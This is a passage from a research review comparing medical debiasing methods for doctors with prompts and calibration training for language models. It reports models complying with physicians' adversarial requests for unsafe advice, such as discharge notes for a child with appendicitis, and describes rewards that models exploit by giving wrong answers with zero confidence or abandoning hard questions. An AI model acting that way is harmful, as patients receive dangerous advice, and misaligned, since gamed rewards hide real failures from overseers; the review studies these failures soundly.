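Feedback clearly improved the interns' accuracy at reading X-rays. It also removed their average overconfidence, which was 8 points without feedback. Their confidence rose too, but by less than their accuracy.

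The researchers' own measure of calibration was R², the share of the variation in interns' confidence that a straight-line fit to their accuracy accounts for. Here it indicates whether the more accurate interns were also more confident. A group could have an R² of 1 while every intern was 30 points overconfident, so this isn't calibration in the usual sense. It also doesn't measure whether an intern was more confident on the X-rays they got right.

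The rise in R² from 0.05 to 0.19 could also be due to chance. If each point on the researchers' graphs is one intern, these values correspond to correlations of about 0.22 and 0.44. With just over 40 interns in each group, a difference that large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. For difficult X-rays, R² was between 0.01 and 0.02 in every group, but the test included only two difficult X-rays.

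Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, used harder cases throughout. They gave 69 Dutch general practice residents 12 written cases, and the residents diagnosed about 42% correctly. After each case, half of the residents saw the correct diagnosis and compared it with their own.

Accuracy was the same in the groups with and without feedback. Overconfidence was 15 points with feedback and 22 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 17 points to an increase of about 3, so feedback could have usefully reduced average overconfidence.

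However, feedback lowered residents' confidence more when their diagnosis was right than when it was wrong. On a scale of 1 to 9, residents with feedback were 0.6 points less confident than the others in right diagnoses, but only 0.2 points less confident in wrong ones. The gap in confidence between right and wrong diagnoses was therefore smaller with feedback (0.8 points) than without it (1.2 points). Kuhn and colleagues suggest that seeing their mistakes made residents more cautious about everything.

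An earlier study by Nederhand found that the same kind of feedback improved calibration on easy cases. Kuhn and colleagues point out that those participants could have improved by learning that they were usually right and giving high ratings every time. Similarly, the adults Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained became better calibrated overall but no better at telling which questions were hard.

### Bias or missing knowledge

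Doctors and psychologists disagree about why these methods do so little. Pat Croskerry, the emergency physician who co-wrote the checklist proposal, holds that many diagnostic errors come from biases in fast, intuitive thinking. In premature closure, for example, a doctor recognizes a familiar pattern, feels sure and stops looking. Slower, analytic thinking can catch the error if something prompts the doctor to think that way. Geoffrey Norman, a McMaster University researcher who worked on the study by Monteiro and colleagues, thinks errors mostly come from gaps in knowledge and experience. In his view, doctors who don't know enough to diagnose a case usually don't know enough to see that they are wrong, so thinking longer won't help them.

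Croskerry's side can cite reviews of known diagnostic errors, which attribute most of them to faulty reasoning and few to missing knowledge. But the reviewers already know the correct diagnosis, and when a chart never mentions it, they can't tell from the chart whether the doctor stopped considering other diagnoses too soon or had never learned to recognize the disease.

Experiments are better evidence, and many support Norman's view. Monteiro and colleagues cite several in which telling residents to slow down and be careful did not improve their accuracy. In the Berlin trial, a prompt to think of alternatives helped little, while a list that included the correct diagnosis helped a lot. Ely and colleagues could also cite this result as support, since they designed such lists to counter the failure to consider a diagnosis. The students must have known something about the listed diseases to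 pick the right one, so at least part of what they lacked was a reminder.

The *Think Twice* results don't fully support either side. Rereading a case adds no medical knowledge, so the physicians who corrected themselves already had the knowledge they needed but hadn't used it. But scores rose only from 22% to 26%, so most errors remained after a second look. Mamede and Schmidt, who co-wrote a 2017 review of the causes of diagnostic error with Norman, describe reflection partly as a way of retrieving and reorganizing knowledge. Some errors probably come from missing knowledge and others from failing to use it, and the proportion seems to depend on the doctor and the case.

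The knowledge and bias accounts differ on whether reflection helps with rare cases. Under the knowledge account, reflection will fail when a doctor has never learned about the disease, and only outside information, such as a reference book or a specialist, will help. The doctor may also stay confident because they have no way to notice what is missing. Under the bias account, the doctor knows the disease but settles on a more common one first, so reflection should recover the right diagnosis.

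The bias account should fit atypical presentations of common diseases better, because the doctor knows what a heart attack is. If premature closure causes the error, listing the findings that don't fit indigestion should make the doctor less confident in that diagnosis and lead to the correct one. Norman's side could reply that a doctor needs experience of heart attacks without chest pain as well as knowledge of the textbook picture. Teaching with many unusual examples should then work better than reflection. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking doctors who missed a diagnosis what signs the disease can cause, since those who list the patient's signs had the knowledge and didn't use it.

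Costa Filho and colleagues inferred that calibration depends on knowledge because it was worse on harder photographs. This is weak evidence, because almost any imperfect judge is worse calibrated on harder cases. Reflection corrected some errors without changing confidence, which is more informative. If one bias caused both the errors and the excess confidence, reflection should also have lowered confidence in the remaining errors.

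### Evidence on difficult cases and on confidence

Few trials measured confidence on difficult cases, and fewer still used atypical ones.

| Intervention | Accuracy on difficult or atypical cases | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate reflection | Small gain for physicians (Mamede and colleagues); none for students on a mix of typical and atypical cases (Lambe and colleagues) | No significant change; overconfidence on harder photographs about the same (Costa Filho and colleagues) |
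| Process checklists | No gain on cases designed to induce bias (O'Sullivan and Schofield) | No significant change in one small trial (McLaughlin and colleagues) |
| Content checklists | Gain on difficult cases in an earlier experiment that Kämmer and colleagues cite | Higher with or without the right diagnosis on the list (Kämmer and colleagues) |
| Feedback | No gain on harder cases (Kuhn and colleagues) | Lower mainly on correct diagnoses (Kuhn and colleagues) |

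There is some evidence that reflection and content checklists improve accuracy on difficult cases, but none of these trials showed a significant reduction in overconfidence on those cases. The trials don't rule out such a reduction, because the evidence comes mainly from six photographs, 12 written cases and two X-rays.

There is less evidence on atypical presentations. Lambe and colleagues used four cases from the collection used in Friedman's experiment, some of them uncommon or atypical, but did not report results for those separately. Kämmer and colleagues used patients with textbook signs and warn that their results may not apply to atypical ones. There is almost no evidence on rare diseases. Monteiro and colleagues included some rare conditions among their 16 cases but did not report whether residents were less likely to reconsider a wrong diagnosis when the disease was rare.

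## Medical debiasing methods used as prompts

Developers can put many of the debiasing methods that doctors have tried into a model's prompt, such as instructions to list alternative diagnoses, look for findings that don't fit, or decline to answer when unsure. This takes no retraining, and some of these instructions help. But few researchers have tried them on rare diseases or atypical presentations, and several measured accuracy but not confidence.

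Forced differentials target a task that models appear to do badly. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The cases unfolded in steps, with questions about the differential diagnosis, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. The hospital group Mass General Brigham's announcement of the study, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, says that every model got more than 90% of final diagnoses right and failed on more than 80% of differentials. The paper says only that failure rates on differentials "often" exceeded 80%.

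The scoring exaggerates this contrast. Models had to select every correct option from a list, and an answer failed if it missed a correct option or included a wrong one. A model that independently judged each of ten options correctly 85% of the time would fail about 80% of such questions, because 0.85¹⁰ is about 0.20. On the study's accuracy measure, which seems to include partial credit, models scored only about 21 points lower on differentials than on final diagnoses.

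The failure rate is weak evidence for what Rao and colleagues infer from it, that models settle too early on a single answer (premature closure), because a model that selected too many diagnoses would fail in the same way. The researchers turned off web search and optional reasoning settings, so the same models may do better in ordinary use. The researchers did not test doctors or sort the cases by rarity.

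### Listing alternatives

One early prompting method was to ask a chat model how sure it was. According to the review of earlier work in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026), Tian and colleagues showed in 2023 that such models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Later researchers borrowed from psychology the idea that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives before deciding.

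*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested that idea on nine models with three sets of factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, once freely and once by choosing among the correct answer and three plausible wrong ones, and stated its confidence both times. When given the choices, GPT-4o improved its accuracy on SimpleQA, the hardest set, from 35% to 73%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.45 to 0.04.

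Nearly all of the improvement came from accuracy, because the options made the right answer much easier to find. GPT-4o mini got 8% of the SimpleQA questions right without options and 47% with them, and its ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.32. If all of that error was overconfidence, its average confidence fell only from about 83% to 79%.

The options also nearly eliminated abstention. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, left 33% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered without options and 2% with them. On TriviaQA, the easiest set, GPT-4o's ECE rose slightly, from 0.07 to 0.08, even though its accuracy improved. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated its confidence. But GPT-4o was wrong on only 4.5% of those questions, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.045 of the 0.08, and the rest must be underconfidence.

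Chhikara's lists always included the correct answer, which makes them more like a complete content checklist than a forced differential. In the Berlin trial with medical students, a complete checklist raised accuracy, while an incomplete one raised confidence without improving accuracy. A model that writes its own differential may likewise leave out the right disease and then choose confidently among the rest.

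A more elaborate method has a model gather evidence for and against each alternative. In the *MedEinst* study, Chen and colleagues built ECR-Agent, a program that takes the open model Qwen3 32B through steps much like deliberate reflection:

1. Name the most likely diagnoses and, separately, summarize the patient's findings without reference to any diagnosis.
2. Mark each finding as present, absent or not mentioned.
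3. Search medical databases for evidence that distinguishes the candidate diseases.
4. Work out what each disease should cause, and reread the case for any expected finding that seems to be missing.
5. Score each disease, then choose one using the scores, the first impression and similar past cases.

The score is a weighted count:

score = w₁ × (matching findings) − w₂ × (conflicting findings) − w₃ × (missing findings)

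ECR-Agent also has a memory. During a training phase, GPT-5 compared ECR-Agent's diagnoses with the correct ones and gave it up to three rounds of feedback on each mistake. ECR-Agent then stored its successful reasoning for later use. It is more than a prompt because it adds outside information and lessons from solved cases.

Chen and colleagues tested ECR-Agent on their pairs of cases, in which changing a decisive finding turns a control case into a trap case with a different diagnosis. The last three columns below show the results on the trap case when the system got the control case right.

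| System, using Qwen3 32B | Control case right | Repeated the diagnosis | Right new diagnosis | Third disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 40.3% | 43.5% | 29.5% | 27.1% |
| Reasoning steps only | 55.5% | 38.3% | 35.9% | 25.7% |
| Reasoning steps and memory | 69.5% | 33.8% | 34.8% | 31.4% |
| MDAgents, a debate among several roles | 29.7% | 40.3% | 34.8% | 24.8% |

The reasoning steps modestly helped the model notice the decisive finding. Adding the memory made the model repeat the old diagnosis less often, but it named a third disease instead, so the share of correct new diagnoses did not rise. The memory mainly improved accuracy on the control cases, where two diagnoses are supposed to be almost equally likely. A score of 69.5% on these near-ties suggests that the model may have learned patterns in this synthetic dataset that would not hold for real patients.

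Using debate to raise alternative diagnoses has had mixed results. MDAgents reduced accuracy on the control cases by about 10 points. *Thinking Like a Clinician* (Lv, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes DxChain, a system that diagnoses patients from hospital records and uses debate only when a diagnosis is ambiguous. One copy of the model argues for the diagnosis, another looks for contrary evidence and overlooked diseases, and a third decides. Lv and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier systems, but DxChain also builds a profile of the patient and plans which evidence to seek, so its accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of the debate.

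### Reminders to be cautious

A simpler approach is to tell the model that it may decline to answer. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested this on five models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*. They used 500 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, and 490 from AfriMed-QA, which draws on medical schools across Africa. They removed the correct option from half of the questions, so the only acceptable response to those was to decline.

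The ordinary prompt already allowed abstention. The safety prompt added that the model must abstain unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct, and that "it is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess." On questions without a correct option, the models chose an invalid answer about 70% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 48% with the safety prompt. These averages were almost the same for both question sets.

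The table gives the share of inappropriate answers with the ordinary prompt, then with the safety prompt. The last two columns come from tests with open-ended questions.

| Model | MedQA, correct option removed | AfriMed-QA, correct option removed | Adversarial requests | Health questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 68% → 47% | 74% → 54% | 21% → 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 82% → 66% | 59% → 51% | 25% → 19% |
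| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 73% → 34% | 90% → 76% | 24% → 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 53% → 45% | 77% → 62% | 34% → 28% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 74% → 48% | 91% → 82% | 45% → 38% |

Grok 3 improved most, but it also got fewer questions right when the correct option was still there. The other four models lost an average of only 1 percentage point of accuracy on those questions, while their rate of invalid answers fell from about 69% to 52%. For these four, the safety prompt increased abstention mainly where abstaining was right.

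This result may not carry over to facts a model has never learned. A model that hasn't learned the correct answer has less basis for detecting that it is missing from the list and rejecting a plausible alternative. The similar results on AfriMed-QA are mildly encouraging, because its questions reflect diseases and conditions that are less well represented in training data. But Handler and colleagues did not measure how often each fact appears in that data, and they did not report calibration, although they asked for a confidence rating with each answer.

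The health questions came from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. Some lacked information that a doctor would want, and others called for a hedged answer. On average, the models answered inappropriately in 30% of the 861 conversations, and the safety prompt reduced this to 23%. But 250 of the conversations contained enough information that a direct answer could not count as premature. Among the rest, the rate without the safety prompt was about 42%.

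The models handled urgent cases much better than apparently harmless ones. When information was missing but the patient might be in danger, they failed to respond appropriately 19% of the time on average. When nothing suggested danger, they answered without asking for the missing information 81% of the time. An atypical heart attack with vague symptoms could easily fall into the second group, because its danger signs are missing.

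"Premature closure" has a broader meaning in these tests than in medicine. When one patient described recurring hand tremors, Grok 3 gave a detailed differential diagnosis and some interim advice. Handler and colleagues count this as premature closure because the model did not first seek more information. A doctor who listed several possible causes would not usually be accused of premature closure. With the safety prompt, Grok 3 mentioned possible causes briefly and focused on advising the patient to see a doctor, and its score rose from 0.08 to 0.75.

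The adversarial requests were 191 messages in which physicians tried to get a model to give unsafe advice. One described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and asked for notes discharging the child with oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied under both prompts. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek R1 also complied but warned of the risk, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro refused.

Some of the models followed an unsafe instruction even though they had identified appendicitis as the likely diagnosis, so a better differential would not have prevented their error. Across all adversarial requests, the safety prompt reduced inappropriate answers from 78% to 65%, and every model still gave them more than half the time.

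Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate of invalid answers when the correct option was missing but the lowest rate on adversarial requests, so a model's tendency to answer too soon seems to depend heavily on the situation. The open-ended results also depend on AI judges. GPT-5.4 judged the answers used for the main figures, including its own, although a second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with it fairly well.

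### Warnings that information may be missing

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stronger warnings make models less confident. It gave five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, each without a warning and with each of three increasingly strong warnings. The mildest said that some clinical details might be incomplete. The strongest said that the information might be insufficient for a definitive diagnosis and told the model to answer cautiously if unsure.

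The table compares results with no warning to results with the strongest warning. Confident errors are wrong answers given with high confidence, shown as a share of all answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% → 83.6% | 80.9% → 79.8% | 3.4% → 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% → 80.4% | 90.9% → 89.5% | 18.0% → 13.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% → 68.2% | 90.1% → 86.0% | 24.8% → 16.2% |
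| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% → 75.0% | 90.8% → 89.5% | 22.2% → 21.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% → 49.6% | 98.7% → 97.1% | 49.8% → 49.2% |

Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that models fail to respond to uncertainty. However, they left the questions unchanged, so the warnings gave no accurate information about any particular question, and there was little reason for a well-calibrated model to lower its confidence. GPT-5 was already close to calibrated, so a large drop would have made it underconfident. Lower ratings could have helped the four overconfident models, but only because their ratings were too high before the warnings.

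The conclusion also leaves out the confident errors, which fell by more than a quarter for GPT-4o and by about a third for GPT-4o mini. Average confidence changed little, so many ratings may have dropped just below the cutoff for a confident error. Without the same figures for right answers, it isn't clear whether the warnings improved discrimination between right and wrong answers or only moved ratings across the cutoff.

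In a second test, the researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option most often, but only 38% of the time, and GPT-5 chose it 19% of the time. The wording may partly explain these low rates, because the question still contained enough information to determine the answer. A model that knew the answer therefore had some reason to reject this option.

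GPT-5's average confidence fell from 81% on the original questions to 69% in this test, where the answer was missing, but it still seldom abstained. A hospital could use this signal by setting its own confidence threshold instead of relying on the model to decline to answer.

Caution can also replace one error with another. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models know when a missing entry justifies answering "no". If a condition is missing from a drug's complete list of warnings, a model can say that the list does not include it, but if the model has only an excerpt, it should answer "unknown". Across three families of models, changing the prompt mostly replaced unjustified "no" answers with needless "unknown" ones. Similar judgments matter in diagnosis, where a record may not mention chest pain because the patient had none or because nobody asked.

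### Warnings about bias and reminders about reasoning

Medical training often teaches doctors about cognitive biases in the hope that they will avoid them. BiasMedQA (2024), an early test of this idea on models, added sentences to exam questions to induce a particular bias. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) instead used a simulated patient who promoted a wrong diagnosis throughout a conversation.

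The researchers turned 1,273 licensing exam questions into conversations with six models from 2024 and earlier. GPT-4o mini played the patient. In the biased version, the patient believed in a plausible wrong answer and stressed the evidence for it, but still mentioned the evidence against it. After three rounds, the model being tested chose one of four answers, such as a diagnosis. The biased patient reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 82% to 74% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 64% to 25%, the rate expected from guessing.

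Zuo and colleagues then tried three instructions in the biased conversations:

| Instruction | Average change in accuracy | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Look for bias in what the patient says | +1.2 points | −2.5 to +7.8 |
| "Consider all relevant medical aspects" before answering | +4.2 points | +2.5 to +5.5 |
| Separate objective facts from the patient's opinions, step by step | −2.3 points | −7.0 to +2.5 |

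Only the broad reminder helped every model. It recovered 4.8 of the 8.5 points that GPT-4o had lost, but only 4.6 of the 39 that GPT-3.5 Turbo had lost. The warning about bias may have done less because a biased account still consists mostly of real symptoms, so the model has no obvious false statement to discount. Zuo and colleagues did not report the effect of these instructions with an unbiased patient, so the broad reminder might make models a little more accurate on any case.

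Passing the finished conversation to a different model worked much better for the weaker models. When OpenAI's o1-mini made the final choice, accuracy in GPT-3.5 Turbo's biased conversations rose from 25% to 64%, but accuracy in GPT-4o's conversations fell by 1 percentage point. Much of the benefit therefore came from using a better model for the diagnosis, although the fresh judgment may also have helped.

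None of these instructions is one of medicine's process checklists. The closest comparison using newer models is Kopka and Feufel's *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, which used instructions based on theories of how people decide in real situations. For 45 real cases, ten ChatGPT models, up to GPT-5.2, advised whether the person should seek emergency care, see a doctor less urgently or manage at home.

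One prompt asked the models to follow recognition-primed decision-making, in which an expert recognizes a familiar situation and mentally tests the first plan that comes to mind. Another used data-frame theory, in which a person forms an explanation and revises it when new facts don't fit. Accuracy was 63.3% with an ordinary prompt, 67.6% with the recognition-primed prompt and 66.7% with the data-frame prompt.

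The prompt based on quick recognition helped at least as much as the one based on revising an explanation, which is some evidence against the view that such prompts work by correcting hasty pattern matching. Most of the gain came from cases suitable for care at home, where the ordinary prompt had made models too cautious. Only two of the 45 cases were emergencies, so the study can't show whether either prompt would make a model miss a dangerous atypical case.

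### Presenting an answer as someone else's

Doctors sometimes ask a colleague to judge a diagnosis because the colleague has no stake in it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested a similar idea without a second model. A chat model receives a conversation divided into turns, each labeled as the user's or its own. The researchers showed models a question and one possible answer, placed in either the model's turn or the user's, and measured how confident the model was that the answer was right.

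Six open models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own. The average difference was 18 percentage points when they gave a percentage, 27 when they chose a phrase such as "somewhat high", and 16 when the researchers used the probability that the model would call the answer true. ECE was 10 to 26 points higher for answers presented as the models' own, depending on the measure. GPT-5.2 was also more confident in such answers, by 8 to 22 points.

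This effect may help explain why Claude Sonnet 4 was so overconfident about the answers that Michael and colleagues had presented to it as its own.

The main experiment may overstate how well the remedy works in practice. The researchers presented each question's four options in turn as the answer, so three quarters of the answers were wrong. Almost anything that lowered confidence would therefore have improved calibration. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the total averaged between 135% and 243% even when the answers appeared to come from the user.

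The effect also appeared on questions without listed options, where ECE was 6 to 18 points higher for answers presented as the model's own. It is less clear that the method improves discrimination, because the extra confidence generally went to right and wrong answers alike. One promising exception was a cluster of wrong answers that models rated near 0% when they came from the user and as high as 60% when they appeared to be the models' own.

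Zuo and colleagues found that models often gave in to a patient's wrong diagnosis, which seems to conflict with these results. But their patient argued for the diagnosis over several rounds, while the users in this experiment only stated an answer. Presenting a diagnosis as someone else's may help if the message only states it, but backfire if the message also argues for it.

In the same study, training models to follow instructions raised their average ECE by 13 points on these exam questions, and putting the question in a chat format added only about 3 more. Most of the miscalibration came from training, although a well-chosen prompt could offset some of it.

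### Unused knowledge and missing knowledge

Prompts can correct some errors because models don't always use what they have learned. GPT-4o answered 82% of the exam questions correctly when the simulated patient was neutral, so a lack of knowledge can't explain its extra errors when the patient was biased. Similarly, the models that Groza and colleagues tested seemed better at listing the signs of a rare disease than at diagnosing the disease from those signs.

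A simple formula shows why the same prompt could help much more with one kind of case than another. Let a be the model's accuracy before the prompt and k the share of cases in which it has learned enough to reach the right diagnosis. If the prompt corrects a fraction r of the errors the model could have avoided and spoils a fraction h of its right answers, then

new accuracy = a + r × (k − a) − h × a

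In an invented example, a prompt corrects 20% of avoidable errors and spoils 5% of right answers. For atypical presentations of common diseases, the model starts at 40% accuracy and has enough knowledge for 90% of cases, so the prompt raises its accuracy to 48%. For ultra-rare diseases, it starts at 5% and has enough knowledge for 10%, so the prompt raises its accuracy to only about 6%. However many avoidable errors a prompt corrects, it can't raise accuracy above the share of cases for which the model has enough knowledge. A longer differential doesn't help if the model has never learned about the disease or can't connect it with the patient's findings.

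Looking things up can raise k, which is one advantage of ECR-Agent's database search over an instruction to think again. A specialist's list of candidate diseases could also raise k if it includes the correct disease.

There is little direct evidence on whether real cases follow this pattern. Most tests used exam questions or ordinary health questions and did not separate rare diseases from common ones. The *MedEinst* pairs come closest to atypical presentations, but they cover only common diseases. Chhikara's hardest questions are a better test of obscure facts, but they aren't about medicine, and the correct answer was always among the listed options.

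When a model lacks the knowledge to diagnose a rare disease, a prompt can still help by making it decline to answer. This requires a signal that separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Qwen 32B's stated confidence separated them well on ultra-rare diseases, so telling the model to answer only when highly confident could screen out many of its errors. Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating them. If Llama relied on that confidence, the same instruction would make it withhold right and wrong diagnoses at about the same rate.

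## Medical debiasing methods used as training signals

Unlike a prompt, which affects one conversation, training changes how a model answers every later question. The closest equivalent to training in medicine is giving doctors feedback on their earlier diagnoses, which seemed to reduce their average overconfidence more than it helped them recognize their own errors.

Models can get far more feedback than doctors. In reinforcement learning, a model answers a question several times, a program scores each answer with a number called a reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model answer 20,000 questions 32 times each, for a total of 640,000 scored answers, whereas the interns in the feedback trial saw 20 X-rays. What a model learns from this feedback depends on whether the reward takes its confidence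 into account.

### How ordinary training can raise confidence

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Often, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Its predictions then serve as the reward.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favor confident answers. They added a random confidence rating to each answer, either high (7 to 10 out of 10) or low (0 to 3). The reward models consistently scored the same answer higher when it had a high rating, even if people had rejected it.

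This bias doesn't always worsen the trained model's calibration. For Llama 3 8B, ordinary training with a reward model lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) in nine of 12 comparisons, partly because accuracy often improved. But when some of the training prompts also asked for a confidence rating, ECE was higher than before training in nine of the 12. The bias seems to harm calibration most when the reward model scores stated confidence directly.

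Leng and colleagues reduced the problem by teaching the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones.

Another common reward is 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong guess then scores the same as "I don't know", so the model gains nothing by admitting doubt. When Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B this way, it gave nearly every answer a confidence of 90% to 100%. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, accuracy barely changed and expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

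*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) suggests one reason this kind of training doesn't correct overconfidence. The base model's sampled answers nearly all had high token probabilities, so the training had few low-probability answers to reinforce. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, gave a smaller gain in accuracy but much better calibration.

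### A reward for accurate confidence

A reward can give the model a reason to state its true chance of being right. Let c be the stated confidence, and let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

reward = 1 − (c − y)²

The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the error in a probability. If the answer has a true chance p of being right, the average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − c²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

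Only the last term depends on c, and it is zero when c equals p. A model that is right 40% of the time and states 85% confidence loses about 0.20 points (0.45²) more per answer than one that states 40%.

Used alone, this reward can score a wrong answer as highly as a right one. When c equals p, the average reward is 1 − p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1 when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model can therefore earn the full reward by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a model with only the confidence reward, and it ended up with zero ECE and zero accuracy.

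Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds a point for a correct answer:

reward = y − (c − y)²

When the model states its true chance of being right, p, its average reward is now p − p(1 − p), or p². Stating that true chance is still its best strategy, and its average reward is also higher when it chooses the answer most likely to be correct.

The balance between the two terms matters most on hard questions. Doubling the confidence term makes the average reward for an honest answer 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below 50%. A useless answer with 0% confidence earns zero, so the model does better by giving up. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained Qwen2.5 3B with both versions on questions that sometimes lacked the information needed to answer them:

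| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR's reward | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Confidence term doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

The doubled term cut accuracy on hard questions by more than half. It caused no such loss on one set of math problems but reduced accuracy to almost zero on another, so the formula alone doesn't predict how much a given reward will reduce accuracy. In a medical model, this kind of mistake could remove correct diagnoses of rare diseases while the calibration figures looked excellent.

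### A penalty for wrong answers

A reward can also train the decision to answer, without asking for a probability. Kalai and colleagues propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the instructions. The average reward for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is above t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but that is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.) A hospital could set a high threshold when a wrong diagnosis is dangerous and a low one when it only wants suggestions.

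The two kinds of reward are closely related. Suppose a model faces the same question at every possible threshold and answers whenever the threshold is below its stated confidence c. Tan and colleagues proved that adding up the rewards over all thresholds encourages honest confidence. If each threshold t has a weight of 2(1 − t), the total is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is RLCR's reward.

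An abstention reward with one fixed threshold teaches a model less about its own confidence than RLCR does. Damani and colleagues tested a reward that gave half a point for abstaining. When they later required the model to answer and state its confidence, its expected calibration error was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. They suggest that the model learned only whether its confidence was above the threshold and stopped attempting difficult questions.

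*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier method for training one model to follow different thresholds failed to make the model's behavior differ between them. The paper proposes a replacement that needs no outside rule for turning confidence into a decision.

### Results of calibration training

RLCR greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. Qwen2.5 7B correctly answered 62.1% of questions like those used in training after RLCR, compared with 63.0% after correctness-only training. The AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69.

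The training improved calibration much more than the prompt did. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained only for correctness to analyze its uncertainty before rating its confidence, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when told to skip that analysis.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, used a related method that trains the confidence rating without rewarding better answers. After the model answers a question, ConfTuner reads the probability it assigns to every possible rating from 0 to 100 and minimizes

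loss = Σ qᵢ × (y − i/100)²

where qᵢ is the probability of rating i. The loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the rating closest to its true chance of being right. This requires no human estimate of what the confidence should have been.

The table gives ECE before and after training. For RLCR, "before" means the same model after correctness-only training. For ConfTuner, it means the unmodified model. The two methods used different sets of unfamiliar questions.

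| Method and model | Familiar kind of question | Unfamiliar questions, average |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| RLCR, OLMo 2 7B | 0.38 → 0.09 | 0.48 → 0.20 |
| RLCR, Qwen3 8B | 0.36 → 0.23 | 0.29 → 0.17 |
| ConfTuner, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 |
| ConfTuner, Ministral 8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 |
| ConfTuner, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 |

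Calibration training carried over to unfamiliar questions in every case, but the calibration error usually remained much larger on those than on familiar questions. The benefit also depended on the model. ConfTuner helped Qwen2.5 7B much less than the other two models and did not change its calibration on school math problems.

Researchers have since extended these methods and applied them to medicine. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds a confidence estimate drawn from the model's reasoning to the one it gives with its answer. In *CARE*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about medical images, using a reward that links its confidence to whether its diagnosis is correct. Their method had the highest accuracy and the lowest ECE of those they compared on three sets of questions. These results are averages over each set, so they don't show whether the model improved on rare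 conditions.

*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes ConRad, which trains a model to rate its confidence in a whole radiology report or in each sentence, so that doctors can decide what to check. For a whole report, the confidence target can be the report's similarity to a reference report. A report that gets ten routine findings right and omits one rare tumor could be very similar to the reference, so training might teach the model to be confident in it. Rating each sentence wouldn't solve this, because no sentence would mention the tumor.

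### Obscure facts

The tests on obscure facts are a better guide to what might happen with rare diseases. On SimpleQA, one of the unfamiliar sets in the RLCR study, the model got only about 12% of the questions right. Its ECE was 0.88 after correctness-only training and 0.34 after RLCR. If all of that error is overconfidence, its average confidence fell from about 100% to 46%, which is a large improvement but still 34 points too high.

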